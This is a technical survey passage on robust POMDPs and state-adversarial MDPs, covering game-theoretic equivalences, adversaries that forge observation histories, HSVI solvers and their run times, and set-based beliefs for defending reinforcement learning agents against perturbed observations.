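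They illustrate the choice with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with one unknown probability for the whole flight, while wind changes the probability from moment to moment. Some cases fall in between, as when a city tries several positions for its drone monitors before settling on one.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho et al., 2026) applies the distinction to sensors. In its example, a rover measures the size and texture of the sand in a corridor. It can cross sand that is large and smooth or small and angular, but gets stuck in the other two kinds. Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover should go around. If it correctly reads "large", a false reading of "smooth" sends it into the corridor. But if it has misread the size as "small", a false "smooth" keeps it out, because small, smooth sand is also impassable.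 Nature would therefore do the most harm with a poor texture sensor in the first case and a good one in the second.

Each measurement is between 70% and 90% accurate. If nature must fix both accuracies in advance, it does best by setting both to 70%, and the rover gets stuck with probability $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. If nature can pick the texture accuracy after seeing the size reading, it chooses 70% after "large" and 90% after "small", which raises the probability to $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.48$.

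Fresh picks can never help the agent, since nature can make the same pick every time. Kraske and colleagues use this to test how far the observation probabilities can drift before a finished policy loses more than a given amount of value. They prove that this margin is never larger for fresh picks than for a single pick, so an engineer can safely use the fresh-pick margin in both cases. Their method also computes it in polynomial time, while their time bound for a single pick is exponential.

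The agent's payoff also depends on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing the probabilities. In another of Bovy and colleagues' examples, the agent has two actions that depend in opposite ways on one probability. If nature moves second, it sets the probability to 0.1 after one action and 0.9 after the other, and the agent gets 30 whatever it does. If nature moves first, it chooses 0.5, and the agent gets 150 by tossing a coin. With a sensor, nature picks the reading before the agent responds to it, so a randomised policy can still prevent nature from knowing the agent's action in advance.

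These assumptions are easy to mix up. Bovy and colleagues note that Saghafian (2018) defines a problem with one fixed but unknown model, then solves it with a method that lets nature change the model. Grand-Clément explains that rectangular sets let researchers adapt the standard algorithms for MDPs, so a modeller may choose one for convenience even when the errors in different states have a common cause.

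### Theorems that turn nature into a player

Bovy and colleagues prove that every robust POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations corresponds to a partially observable stochastic game. This is a game over time between the agent and nature, in which each player may see only part of the state. Each pair of policies has the same value in the game as in the robust POMDP. If the number of steps is fixed, the agent has an optimal policy, and swapping the maximum over the agent's policies and the minimum over nature's does not change the value. Bovy and colleagues leave open whether this swap is valid for discounted rewards without a time limit.

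Two papers from 2026 prove an equivalence in both directions. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, deal with goals such as reaching a target or avoiding a bad state forever. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, deal with rewards. Both papers require the following conditions:

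- The numbers of states, actions and observations are finite.
- The uncertainty set is rectangular, with a separate pick for each combination of state and action.
- The allowed probabilities for each combination form a polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners, and the model lists every corner.
- Nature picks afresh at each step, after the agent acts.

The game splits each step in two. The agent chooses an action, and then nature chooses a corner of the polytope. An accuracy between 0.7 and 0.9 has two corners, 0.7 and 0.9, and nature can produce an accuracy of 0.8 by choosing each with equal probability. A finite set of moves therefore covers the whole range.

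The conversion in the other direction starts from a game in which the players alternate and turns each of the opponent's options into a corner. The opponent in a game may observe something between the agent's move and its own, but nature in a robust POMDP moves in the same step as the agent. The conversion therefore adds a state in which the agent has only one action, so that nature can make its observation there.

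The theorem states that the agent can guarantee the same probability of achieving a goal in both models. It also covers the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, the long-run average, the discounted sum, and the total over unlimited steps if no reward is negative. Measures of risk are covered too if they depend only on the distribution of the total, such as the average over the worst 5% of outcomes.

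Discounting needs an adjustment, because one step of the robust POMDP takes two steps in the game. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, a discount factor of $\beta^2$ in the robust POMDP becomes $\beta$ in the game, and

$$\sum_i \beta^{2i+1} r_i = \beta \sum_i (\beta^2)^i r_i.$$

A robust POMDP with a discount factor of 0.81 becomes a game with a discount factor of 0.9, and the game's value is 0.9 times that of the POMDP. Converting a game to a robust POMDP requires no rescaling.

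The equivalence doesn't make either problem easy. The paper on rewards notes that no algorithm can always decide whether the agent can guarantee an expected discounted reward above a given threshold, although algorithms can approximate the best guarantee as closely as desired.

### An SA-MDP as a robust POMDP

If the adversary in an SA-MDP may randomise, its options in state $s$ are all the probability distributions over the perturbation set $B(s)$, written $\Delta(B(s))$. The matching set of kernels is

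$$\mathcal{O} = \prod_s \Delta(B(s)).$$

This set is rectangular because $B(s)$ limits each state separately. If $B(s)$ is finite, $\Delta(B(s))$ is a polytope, and each corner is a distribution that assigns probability 1 to one observed state.

The 2026 theorems allow uncertainty only in the transitions and require each state to produce its observation with certainty, a condition that still has to be met here. Bovy and colleagues show how to meet it by making the uncertain observation part of the state. For an SA-MDP, this is easiest in two half-steps. The world first moves to its next state $s'$ while the agent waits. Nature then picks a distribution over $B(s')$, and the process moves to a pair $(s', \hat s)$, of which the agent sees only $\hat s$. A single combined step would also work, but it would need a corner for every combination of false states. With ten possible next states and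 nine possible observations for each, that is about 3.5 billion corners, compared with nine for each next state in the two-step version.

A finite SA-MDP is therefore a robust POMDP if the adversary makes a new choice at each step and can use the history. Zhang and colleagues' original adversary follows a fixed rule instead. The fixed rule makes no difference against an agent without memory, but it can against an agent with memory.

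In one example, an agent is in a corridor of five cells, and the adversary can shift the agent's apparent position by at most one cell. In half of all runs the agent is equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 3, and in the other half it is equally likely to be in cell 3 or cell 5. The agent knows which kind of run it is in from an earlier observation that the adversary couldn't alter. It then sees its apparent position once and guesses its cell.

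An adversary that uses the history shows cell 2 in the first kind of run and cell 4 in the second, and the agent is right half the time. An adversary with a fixed rule has to treat cell 3 the same way in both kinds of run. If it shows cell 3 as cell 2, the agent can't tell cell 3 from cell 1 but can still tell it from cell 5. The agent is then right 75% of the time, and no fixed rule can reduce that further.

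The equivalence theorems also don't cover a perturbation set that contains every point within a distance $\epsilon$, because that set is infinite. Digital images avoid this problem in principle because each pixel has finitely many brightness levels, but there are far too many possible images to list.

Not every robust POMDP allows for an attack, either. Kraske and colleagues assume that a reading with probability zero in the original model keeps probability zero. If the original sensor always reports the true state, their set of possible sensors contains only that one, however large the permitted drift. Their method can measure tolerance to a noisy sensor that gets worse, but it would not cover an adversary that shows readings the original sensor never produces in the current state.

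### When intent matters

When an agent plans for the worst case in an SA-MDP, the same policy is best whether an opponent picks the most damaging observations or a faulty sensor happens to produce them. The agent only needs to know which observations are possible in each state. Evidence about the cause can still help a designer choose that set. A miscalibrated sensor may justify a small set and an error that is chosen once and then stays fixed, while an opponent who watches the agent calls for a model in which the error is chosen again at each step.

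Knowing an opponent's intent also helps the agent infer the true state, because the agent can then estimate how likely the opponent is to show a given observation in each state. The worst kernel doesn't provide fixed probabilities for Bayes' rule, because it depends on the agent's policy.

The opponent's aims also matter if they are not exactly opposed to the agent's. Suppose that in the tiger problem an opponent controls each reading with probability 0.15 and wants the agent to open the left-hand door whatever is behind it. When it controls a reading, it therefore reports that the tiger is on the right. A "left" reading must then be true, and the agent can earn 10 by opening the right-hand door. An agent that prepares for any false report can rely only on a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left after one "left" reading, so it keeps listening when it could have opened the right-hand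 door.

Finally, the agent may not know whether an adversary is present. In the three-state example from the previous section, a policy that trusts its observations is worth 100 without an adversary and 0 with one, while tossing a coin is worth 50 either way. Worst-case planning leads to the coin toss even if attacks are very rare, but the trusting policy has a higher average value whenever an adversary is present in fewer than half of runs.

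## The problem as a game with one uninformed player

Against an adversary that adapts, a policy can at most guarantee the agent a certain expected reward no matter what the adversary does. How large that reward is depends on where the agent starts, whether it randomises and whether it remembers. The three-state example of Zhang and colleagues shows all three effects.

### What the agent can guarantee

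The three states form a cycle from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. The agent gets a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and the discount factor is 0.99.

A memoryless agent gains nothing here by responding to its observations. The adversary can show state 1 at every step, so the agent's probability of staying is always the one it uses for state 1. A policy that uses this probability regardless of the observation guarantees at least as high a value. The table therefore lists only policies that ignore the observations, and their values are the same against every adversary.

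| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 at each step | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Move on once, then always stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Move on twice, then always stay | 99 | 0 | 99 |

Without memory or randomness, the agent can always stay, always move on, or follow a fixed table that gives different actions for different observations. Any such table is worth 0, because the adversary can trigger the wrong action in every state. From state 1, the better of the first two options guarantees 33.7, choosing by a fair coin flip guarantees 50, and a suitably biased coin guarantees about 61. Randomising helps because an agent that can't tell the states apart and can't remember would otherwise repeat the same mistake forever.

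Zhang and colleagues also use the example to prove that no memoryless policy is best from every state. To get 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always stay, whatever it sees, because any chance of moving on lowers its reward. But always staying is worth 0 from state 1, where flipping the coin is worth 50.

### A forged history

The last two policies in the table use memory, because the agent counts its steps. An agent that knows its starting state can guarantee 100, whichever state that is, by moving on once if it starts in state 1 and otherwise staying. An agent that doesn't know could try to learn its starting state from its observations, by staying at first and moving on only if they keep showing state 1.

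Zhang and colleagues left adversaries with memory to future work, and nobody had settled whether a policy with memory could be best from every state. In September 2026, Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that no policy with memory is best from every state in this example.

Suppose there were such a policy. It would have to earn 100 from state 3, as always staying does, and at least 50 from state 1, as the coin does. Start the agent in state 1 and let the adversary report the true state at every step. To earn anything, the agent must move on with positive probability at some step. Up to the first such step, it has seen only state 1 and has always stayed.

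Now suppose the agent starts in state 3 and the adversary shows state 1 at every step. The agent's history is the same as before, so it stays in state 3, earning 1 each time, until it reaches the step at which it moves on with positive probability. If it moves on, it earns nothing at that step and leaves state 3. Its value from state 3 is therefore below 100, which contradicts the assumption.

Waiting longer before moving does not help the agent, because the adversary can forge a history of any length. For example, an agent could stay for ten steps, move on once if every observation showed state 1, and then stay permanently. It earns 90.4 from state 1 if the adversary is truthful, but only 9.6 from state 3 if the adversary forges the ten observations.

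The proof assumes that the agent doesn't see its rewards, so its history contains only observations and actions. Staying earns 1 in state 3 and nothing in state 1, so an agent that saw each reward would detect the forgery after one step. The assumption suits a trained agent in use, which often has no reward signal.

Memory still improves the guarantee. The agent can secretly pick one of three plans with equal probability: always stay, move on once and then stay, or move on twice and then stay. This guarantees 66.3 from every state, compared with about 61 for the best memoryless policy. No policy can guarantee more than 66.7 from all three states, because if the adversary always shows the same state and the agent is equally likely to start anywhere, the agent earns at most 2/3 per step on average.

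Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that every finite SA-MDP has a policy with the highest possible guarantee if the probabilities of the starting states are given. This policy forms a Nash equilibrium with some policy of the adversary, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. The proof covers discounted rewards without a time limit, a case that Bovy and colleagues had left open for robust POMDPs in general. Kaplowitz and colleagues solve the game for a limited number of steps and then let that number grow, which works because discounting makes the distant steps negligible.

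### The one-sided game

To compute such a policy, researchers use a model in which the adversary is a full player. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2023) studies games over time in which only one side lacks information. A one-sided partially observable stochastic game (one-sided POSG) is a tuple $(S, A_1, A_2, \Omega, T, R, \gamma)$. Here, player 1 is the agent, with actions $A_1$, and player 2 is the adversary, with actions $A_2$.

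At each stage, only player 2 sees the state $s$. The players choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ at the same time. Player 1 earns $R(s, a_1, a_2)$ without seeing it, and player 2 loses the same amount. The game then moves to state $s'$ and produces an observation $o$ from $\Omega$ with probability $T(o, s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$. Player 2 sees all of this, while player 1 sees only $o$ and its own action. According to *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019), player 2 is uncertain only about the action player 1 is about to take.

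This imbalance makes the game easier to analyse. Player 2 has seen everything player 1 has seen, so player 1's belief over the states is enough to describe the position. If both players lacked information, each would also have to reason about what the other believed. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022) describe extending dynamic programming to that general case as an open question, and answer it with their own solver in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*.

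An SA-MDP doesn't quite fit the definition, because its players take turns. Kaplowitz and colleagues fix this by splitting each step into two micro-stages. They add a copy $\bar s$ of each state $s$ to represent the moment after the adversary reports and before the agent acts.

1. In state $s$, the adversary picks a report $\hat s$ from $B(s)$, and the agent has to play a dummy action. The game moves to $\bar s$ with certainty, and the agent observes $\hat s$.
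2. In state $\bar s$, the agent picks an action $a$, and the adversary has to play a dummy action. The game moves to $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a blank observation that only marks the start of a new step.

The original definition of a one-sided POSG gives the players the same actions in every state, so Kaplowitz and colleagues add state-dependent limits on which actions are available. Without these limits, the players could use meaningless choices as signals. The agent's limits must be the same in all the states it considers possible, or it could learn something about the true state from its available actions. The construction meets this condition because the agent always knows which micro-stage it is in.

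As in the conversion of robust POMDPs, one step becomes two, so the discount factor becomes $\sqrt\gamma$. Here the rewards are also divided by $\sqrt\gamma$, which keeps the total discounted reward the same. For the three-state example, the new discount factor is about 0.995 and a reward of 1 becomes 1.005. Each pair of strategies has the same value in both models, and an equilibrium of one corresponds to an equilibrium of the other. Garrido-Merchán calls a map that preserves values and solutions an exact reduction. This one only doubles the number of states.

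### A game that turns on the adversary's memory

Kaplowitz and colleagues checked their method on a two-step game that they could also solve by hand. The agent first goes left or right. Going left leads to state 2 or 3, and going right leads to state 1 or 2, with equal probability in each case. The agent then sees a report of its state and either bets or passes.

| True state | Reports the adversary may make | Payoff for betting | Payoff for passing |
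|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 or 1 | −2 | 0 |

The full game has a third action at each step, but it never benefits the agent. If the reports were truthful, the agent would bet in state 2 and pass in the other states, for an average of 1.

The adversary wants to make state 2 and the alternative look the same. After the agent goes left, the alternative is state 3, so the adversary should report state 2 as 3. After the agent goes right, the alternative is state 1, so the adversary should report state 1 as 2 and report state 2 truthfully. An adversary with no memory must treat state 2 the same way in both cases. Its best compromise is to report state 2 as 3 half the time, which lets the agent earn 0.25. An adversary that remembers the agent's first move can choose the right reports in each case, and the agent's value falls to 0. The agent can always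 guarantee 0 by betting regardless of the report, because it is in state 2 half the time.

Kaplowitz and colleagues describe 0.25 as the value when both players are memoryless, but their calculation lets the agent choose its policy after the adversary has fixed its rule. An agent that doesn't know the rule can still secure 0.25 against every memoryless adversary, but only if it remembers its first move. It goes left or right at random and bets only when the report proves that it is in state 2, which is a report of "2" after going left or "3" after going right. A memoryless agent that must commit to its policy first can guarantee only 0. The paper lists going left and betting only on the report "2" as the agent's half of a memoryless equilibrium, but this policy would earn −0.5 against an adversary that always reported state 2 as 3.

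So the fall in value from 0.25 to 0 is the adversary's gain from remembering, and it occurs even when the agent also has memory. When both players had memory, the solver found a value of 0 to within about $10^{-8}$.

### A belief that contains the adversary's strategy

Suppose player 1 knows player 2's strategy $\nu$, which gives the probability of each action in each state and may change with the history. After playing $a_1$ and observing $o$, player 1 updates its belief $b$ to

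$$b'(s') = \frac{1}{\eta} \sum_{s} b(s) \sum_{a_2} T(o, s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\, \nu(a_2 \mid s),$$

where $\eta$ is the total probability of observing $o$. Player 1's own strategy doesn't appear, because player 1 knows which action it took. In an SA-MDP, each micro-stage contributes one half of the update. The agent corrects its belief when it sees the report $\hat s$, and then predicts where its action $a$ will take it:

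$$b_{\hat s}(s) = \frac{\nu(\hat s \mid s)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} \nu(\hat s \mid s'')\, b(s'')}, \qquad b'(s') = \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b_{\hat s}(s).$$

This is the POMDP update with the adversary's strategy as the observation kernel, and the agent rarely knows that strategy.

In the two-step game, suppose the agent went left and sees the report "3". If the adversary always reports state 3 truthfully, the agent's belief in state 2 depends on how often the adversary reports state 2 as "3".

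| Probability of reporting state 2 as 3 | Belief in state 2 after the report "3" | Expected payoff of betting | Expected payoff of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | −2/3 | −1/3 |
| 2/3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The solver found an equilibrium with a probability of 2/3. The report "2" then appears one time in six and the agent gains 2, while the report "3" appears five times in six and the agent loses 0.4, so its average payoff is 0. But any probability from 2/3 to 1 holds the agent to 0, so even an agent that assumes equilibrium play can't tell whether its belief should be 0.4, 0.5 or something in between.

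Putting the two micro-stages together gives an equation for the best value the agent can guarantee from a belief:

$$V(b) = \min_{\nu} \sum_{\hat s} P(\hat s \mid b, \nu) \max_{a} \Big[ \sum_s b_{\hat s}(s) R(s, a) + \gamma V(b') \Big].$$

The adversary chooses how its reports depend on the state, and the agent makes the best reply to the resulting belief. The equation gives the correct value, but an agent that acts on it directly isn't safe. At a belief of 0.4, betting and passing are equally good, so passing on every "3" is a best reply as long as the adversary keeps to its equilibrium strategy. But an adversary that noticed the agent always passing could report state 2 as 3 every time, and the agent would earn −0.5 on average instead of 0.

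### Playing safely without the belief

Horák and colleagues give the agent a way to play without knowing $\nu$. The agent keeps a vector $\alpha$ with one number for each state. If the true state is $s$, the rest of the agent's plan guarantees an expected reward of $\alpha(s)$, whatever the adversary does. Each row of the first table in this section is such a vector. For example, always staying gives $(0, 100, 100)$.

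Written for an SA-MDP, a vector is built from the action probabilities $\pi(a \mid \hat s)$ for the current step and from further vectors $\alpha_{\hat s, a}$ for what comes after each report and action:

$$\alpha(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \Big[ R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, \alpha_{\hat s, a}(s') \Big].$$

This resembles the worst-case equation for a memoryless policy, except that the plan for the future now depends on what the agent saw and did. The minimum is over every report the adversary may make in state $s$, so the guarantee holds for any adversary strategy, including one that mixes reports or changes over time.

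At the start, the agent picks the vector with the highest average $\sum_s b(s)\alpha(s)$ under its initial belief. It then repeatedly draws an action from the probabilities attached to its current vector and switches to $\alpha_{\hat s, a}$, without having to compute another belief. If it follows the plan for $K$ steps and then acts arbitrarily, it falls short of the guarantee by at most $\gamma^K$ times the range of possible values. In the three-state example, the shortfall after 1,000 steps is about 0.004.

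Suppose the agent in that example believes it is equally likely to start in state 1 or state 3. Always staying averages 50, as does moving on once, but moving on twice averages 99, so the agent moves on twice and then stays. If it actually started in state 2, it gets 0. The method doesn't require knowing the adversary's strategy, but it still requires knowing the starting probabilities.

In the two-step game, the same calculation favours the safe policy. After the agent goes left, always betting has the vector $(-2, 2, -2)$, which averages 0 when states 2 and 3 are equally likely. Betting only on the report "2" has the vector $(-2, -1, 0)$, which averages −0.5. The second plan averages less because its value in state 2 is calculated for the worst report there.

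The agent can also work out its next move during play instead of following a stored plan. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, build on a procedure by Horák and colleagues that keeps one belief and one vector and solves a small optimisation problem at each stage. They compute the belief as though the opponent chose its actions uniformly at random, a crude assumption that is acceptable because the guarantee comes from the vector.

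The adversary's equilibrium strategy depends on the agent's belief, which the adversary can compute exactly because it knows its own strategy and sees everything the agent sees.

### Heuristic search value iteration

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) finds good vectors. Smith and Simmons introduced it for POMDPs in 2004, and Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček adapted it to one-sided games in 2017 in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best value $V^*(b)$ and narrows the gap between them where it matters for the starting belief.

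The lower bound at a belief $b$ is the highest average $\sum_s b(s)\alpha(s)$ among the vectors found so far. Each vector comes from a plan that the agent could really follow, so the bound is always valid. The upper bound comes from a list of beliefs at which the algorithm has already capped the value. A cap at one belief also limits the value at nearby beliefs, because $V^*$ can't change faster than a known rate. If $L_0$ and $U_0$ are the lowest and highest possible totals, the rate is

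$$\delta = \frac{U_0 - L_0}{2}$$

per unit of distance, where the distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. In the three-state example, the bounds start at 0 and 100 everywhere and $\delta$ is 50.

The algorithm then explores one possible course of the game at a time.

1. At the current belief, it solves the game for a single stage twice, using the lower bound and then the upper bound as the value of everything that follows. Each is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The solutions give a new vector and a new cap.
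2. It considers each combination of the agent's action and the next observation, and multiplies its probability by the amount by which the gap there exceeds a permitted level. It moves to the belief that follows the combination with the largest product.
3. It stops descending when no combination has a positive product, then updates the earlier beliefs on the way back. It starts again from the initial belief until the gap there is at most $\epsilon$, the error the user will accept.

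In step 2, the algorithm takes the agent's strategy from the game with the upper bound and the adversary's strategy from the game with the lower bound. Each player therefore acts on the estimate more favourable to it, which leads the search to beliefs where the bounds still differ.

The permitted gap starts at $\epsilon$ and grows to roughly $\epsilon/\gamma^t$ at depth $t$, because discounting makes later errors matter less. For an error of 1% of the range between $L_0$ and $U_0$, the search may have to reach depth 44 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, 459 if it is 0.99, and about 4,600 if it is 0.999.

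HSVI always finishes. When the algorithm closes the gap at one belief, it also closes it at all beliefs within some distance $D$, and a finite number of such neighbourhoods covers all possible beliefs. But $D$ may have to be tiny. For an SA-MDP, Kaplowitz and colleagues give the sufficient condition

$$D < \frac{(1 - \sqrt\gamma)^2\, \epsilon}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards in the converted game. Several of their experiments have a fixed number of steps, which they imitate with $\gamma = 0.999$. If the rewards span a range of 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, $D$ must be below about $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$. The theorem then promises that the algorithm will stop but gives no useful idea of when. In their tests, it stopped much sooner than this bound suggests.

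### Freeway and the growth of run time

The largest realistic test used *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Kaplowitz and colleagues listed every situation that the agent could reach in 12 decisions and merged those that behaved alike. Each decision lasted 30 frames, so the 12 decisions covered about six seconds of play.

Observation attacks were harmless in the standard version of the game because it always starts the same way, so the agent could learn a fixed sequence of moves and ignore the screen. The researchers therefore let the game run for random lengths of time and searched for two starting situations whose screens were similar enough for the adversary to swap. They gave each situation a probability of one half. The adversary could change a screen by a Euclidean distance of at most 500, and the two starting screens were 487 apart. A change of 500 alters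 each pixel by 2.73 grey levels if spread evenly, or could turn three pixels from black to white if concentrated.

| Setting | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.857 |
| Both players use history | 0.817 |
| Both players memoryless (approximate) | 0.759 |

The adversary lowers the agent's value by 0.098 when both are memoryless and by 0.040 when both use history, so memory on both sides removes more than half of the loss. In the two-step game, memory favoured the adversary instead, and Kaplowitz and colleagues note that in theory it can favour either side. The size of the effect is weak evidence about *Freeway* in general, because the researchers had to build the ambiguity into the start. The memoryless figure is approximate, whereas HSVI bounds the value with history between 0.8166 and 0.8169.

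The solver took 2.07 seconds on *Freeway*, but run time grows quickly in games with less repetition. The next table gives results for randomly generated games with four actions. The first four rows are averages over five games, and the last is a single larger test.

| Steps | States | Run time in seconds | Explorations from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | under 0.01 | 6 |
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 | 28 |
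| 6 | 12,263 | 1.48 | 257 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52.5 | 2,564 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 | 18,000 |

Kaplowitz and colleagues report that every two additional steps multiply the run time by 20 to 30, but the figures in the table give factors of about 18, 35 and 42. Even at a factor of 30, a 20-step game would take about 1,700 years on the same processor core. Memory is a more immediate limit, since the ten-step game already needed 8.6 gigabytes. The number of histories the agent must tell apart matters more than the length of the game. *Freeway* ran quickly despite its 12 steps because merging left only 5,242 distinct groups of histories, compared with 87,375 in the eight-step random games.

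A simulated walking robot takes hundreds of steps per run and has continuous observations, so an exact solution is far from feasible. Kaplowitz and colleagues suggest looking only a few steps ahead or estimating values with neural networks trained through self-play, but either approach would lose the guarantee.

### Earlier work and the hardness of defence

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, by McMahan, Wu and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in December 2023 and at a conference in 2024. It treats defence against observation attacks as a partially observable game in which the players take turns and may use their whole histories. It proves that if the attacker's only aim is to harm the agent, the agent's half of any Nash equilibrium is an optimal defence. It also states that any planning algorithm for zero-sum games of this type would find such a defence. Kaplowitz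 and colleagues later present their method as the first algorithmic route to approximate equilibria of SA-MDPs with history, which is true only in a narrow sense given this earlier work.

McMahan and colleagues didn't provide or test such an algorithm for observation attacks. The 2026 paper adds the conversion to the form that HSVI needs, a solver with a proven error bound, and the forged-history theorem. It cites the earlier work only in a list of broader attack and defence models. It also cites Liang and colleagues (2024), who computed approximate equilibria of a similar game in which each perturbation must stay close to the previous one.

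McMahan and colleagues also prove that computing a defence within any fixed error of the best is NP-hard, even if both players are memoryless. A fast general solver is therefore unlikely, because nobody knows an algorithm for NP-hard problems whose run time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof starts from any POMDP whose sensor gives one fixed reading $o(s)$ in each state, and lets the perturbation set $B(s)$ contain only that reading. The adversary then has no choice to make, so the best defence is the best policy for the POMDP, which is already NP-hard to find. The problem is hard because the agent lacks information, and it would be just as hard with an ambiguous sensor and no adversary.

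Other attacks are easier to defend against. McMahan and colleagues show that an agent can compute an optimal defence in polynomial time if it sees the true state and the attacker can alter only the agent's actions or rewards, or the state itself. With a fixed number of steps, the agent can work backwards from the last one, choosing at each state the action that does best after the attacker's reply. This method fails under observation attacks because the agent no longer knows which state it is in, and so which of these actions to take.

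The agent may also be able to avoid being deceived. In one experiment, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid with patches of lava, and the attacker can interfere only in two opposite corners. The best ordinary route earns 3 without an attack and −100 under the worst observation attack. The defended policy still earns 3 because it takes a path between the two corners, where the attacker cannot interfere. In an SA-MDP, the perturbation set of each state on such a path contains only the true state, and an agent that plans for the whole game can choose the path for that reason.

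## Beliefs as sets of possible states

An agent that doesn't know the adversary's strategy can't calculate the correct probabilities of the states it may be in, but it can keep a list of the states that its observations haven't ruled out. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) use such a list as a reinforcement learning agent's belief. (They are not the Sun and Zheng who developed PA-AD.) To maintain the list, the agent only needs to know how far the adversary can shift an observation and which states can follow which.

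### Updating the set

Let $M_t$ be the set of states that are still possible at time $t$, and let $B_\epsilon(\hat s)$ be the set of states within a distance $\epsilon$ of the observation $\hat s$. The agent starts with $M_0 = B_\epsilon(\hat s_0)$. After taking action $a_t$ and seeing $\hat s_{t+1}$, it computes

$$M'_t = \{s' : T(s' \mid s, a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in M_t\}, \qquad M_{t+1} = M'_t \cap B_\epsilon(\hat s_{t+1}).$$

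The agent collects every state it could have reached from the old set, then keeps those close enough to the new observation. This is the predict-and-correct update of a POMDP without the probabilities.

If $\epsilon$ and the transitions are right, the agent never excludes the true state:

- If $s_t$ is in $M_t$, then $s_{t+1}$ is in $M'_t$, because the world moves only to states with positive probability.
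- The adversary must show an observation within $\epsilon$ of $s_{t+1}$, so $s_{t+1}$ is also in $B_\epsilon(\hat s_{t+1})$ and therefore in $M_{t+1}$.

The second line also shows that $s_0$ is in $M_0$. The proof does not depend on how the errors arise, so it holds for independent noise, for a sensor that repeats one mistake, and for an adversary that has studied the agent's policy.

### A corridor with reports that may be off by one

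Suppose an agent moves exactly one cell to the right at each step in a long corridor, and each report of its position may be off by one cell. The first report is 4, so the agent is in cell 3, 4 or 5. After it moves, the possible cells are 4, 5 and 6. The second report is 6, which allows cells 5, 6 and 7, so only 5 and 6 remain. After the agent moves again, it is in cell 6 or 7.

| Third report | Cells the report allows | Cells that remain |
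|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 6, 7 |
| 7 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7 |
| 8 | 7, 8, 9 | 7 |

If the agent is in cell 6, the adversary can report 5, 6 or 7. An adversary that wants to keep the agent uncertain will avoid 5, because that report would reveal the cell. If the agent is in cell 7, the adversary will avoid 8 for the same reason.

The adversary revealed information about the agent's cell by changing its error between the first two reports. If it had kept the same error throughout, the reports would have risen by one at each step and three cells would have remained possible forever. Random errors are much less harmful here. If each report were equally likely to be one too low, correct or one too high, the agent would know its exact cell within ten reports with probability 0.97, since one error in each direction is enough to identify it.

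### What a Bayes filter adds, and what it risks

Now suppose the agent keeps probabilities, and assumes that every starting cell is equally likely and that each of the three possible errors has probability 1/3. Its belief then gives equal probability to every cell in the set and zero to all others. The probabilities are equal because, under this noise model, the reports are equally likely from every remaining cell. After the reports 4, 6 and 7, cells 6 and 7 each have probability 1/2.

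The adversary can make these weights wrong. Suppose cell 7 has a door. Turning to go through it is worth 10 in cell 7 and −2 in any other cell, while walking on is worth 3 everywhere. If the agent gives equal weight to cells 6 and 7, it expects 4 from turning, so it turns. If it gives equal weight to cells 5, 6 and 7, it expects 2 from turning, so it walks on.

The adversary can therefore report 4, 6 and 7 when the agent started in cell 4, and 4, 5 and 6 when it started in cell 5. In the first case the agent turns in cell 6, where there is no door, and in the second it walks past the door in cell 7. If the two starting cells are equally likely, it earns 0.5 on average. An agent that prepares for the worst cell in its set walks on in both cases and earns 3. But if the errors were uniform noise, the weights would be right, and the cautious agent would earn 1 less on average by walking on when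 the set is {6, 7}.

*A probabilistic interpretation of set-membership filtering* (Benavoli and Piga, 2015) shows that updating a set of possible states is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule to all the probability distributions on that set. The uniform distribution is only one of these, so a filter that assumes it is not equivalent to updating the set. The paper also shows that the distribution with the lowest expected value puts all its probability on a single state, so an agent that prepares for the worst state in its set also prepares for the worst distribution.

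Keeping a set of possible states helps only if the size of each error is limited. In the earlier example, the adversary sometimes gained control of a left-or-right reading, so any reading could be false. An agent that keeps a set can therefore never rule out either side, even though the majority of readings is usually correct.

### Origins in control theory

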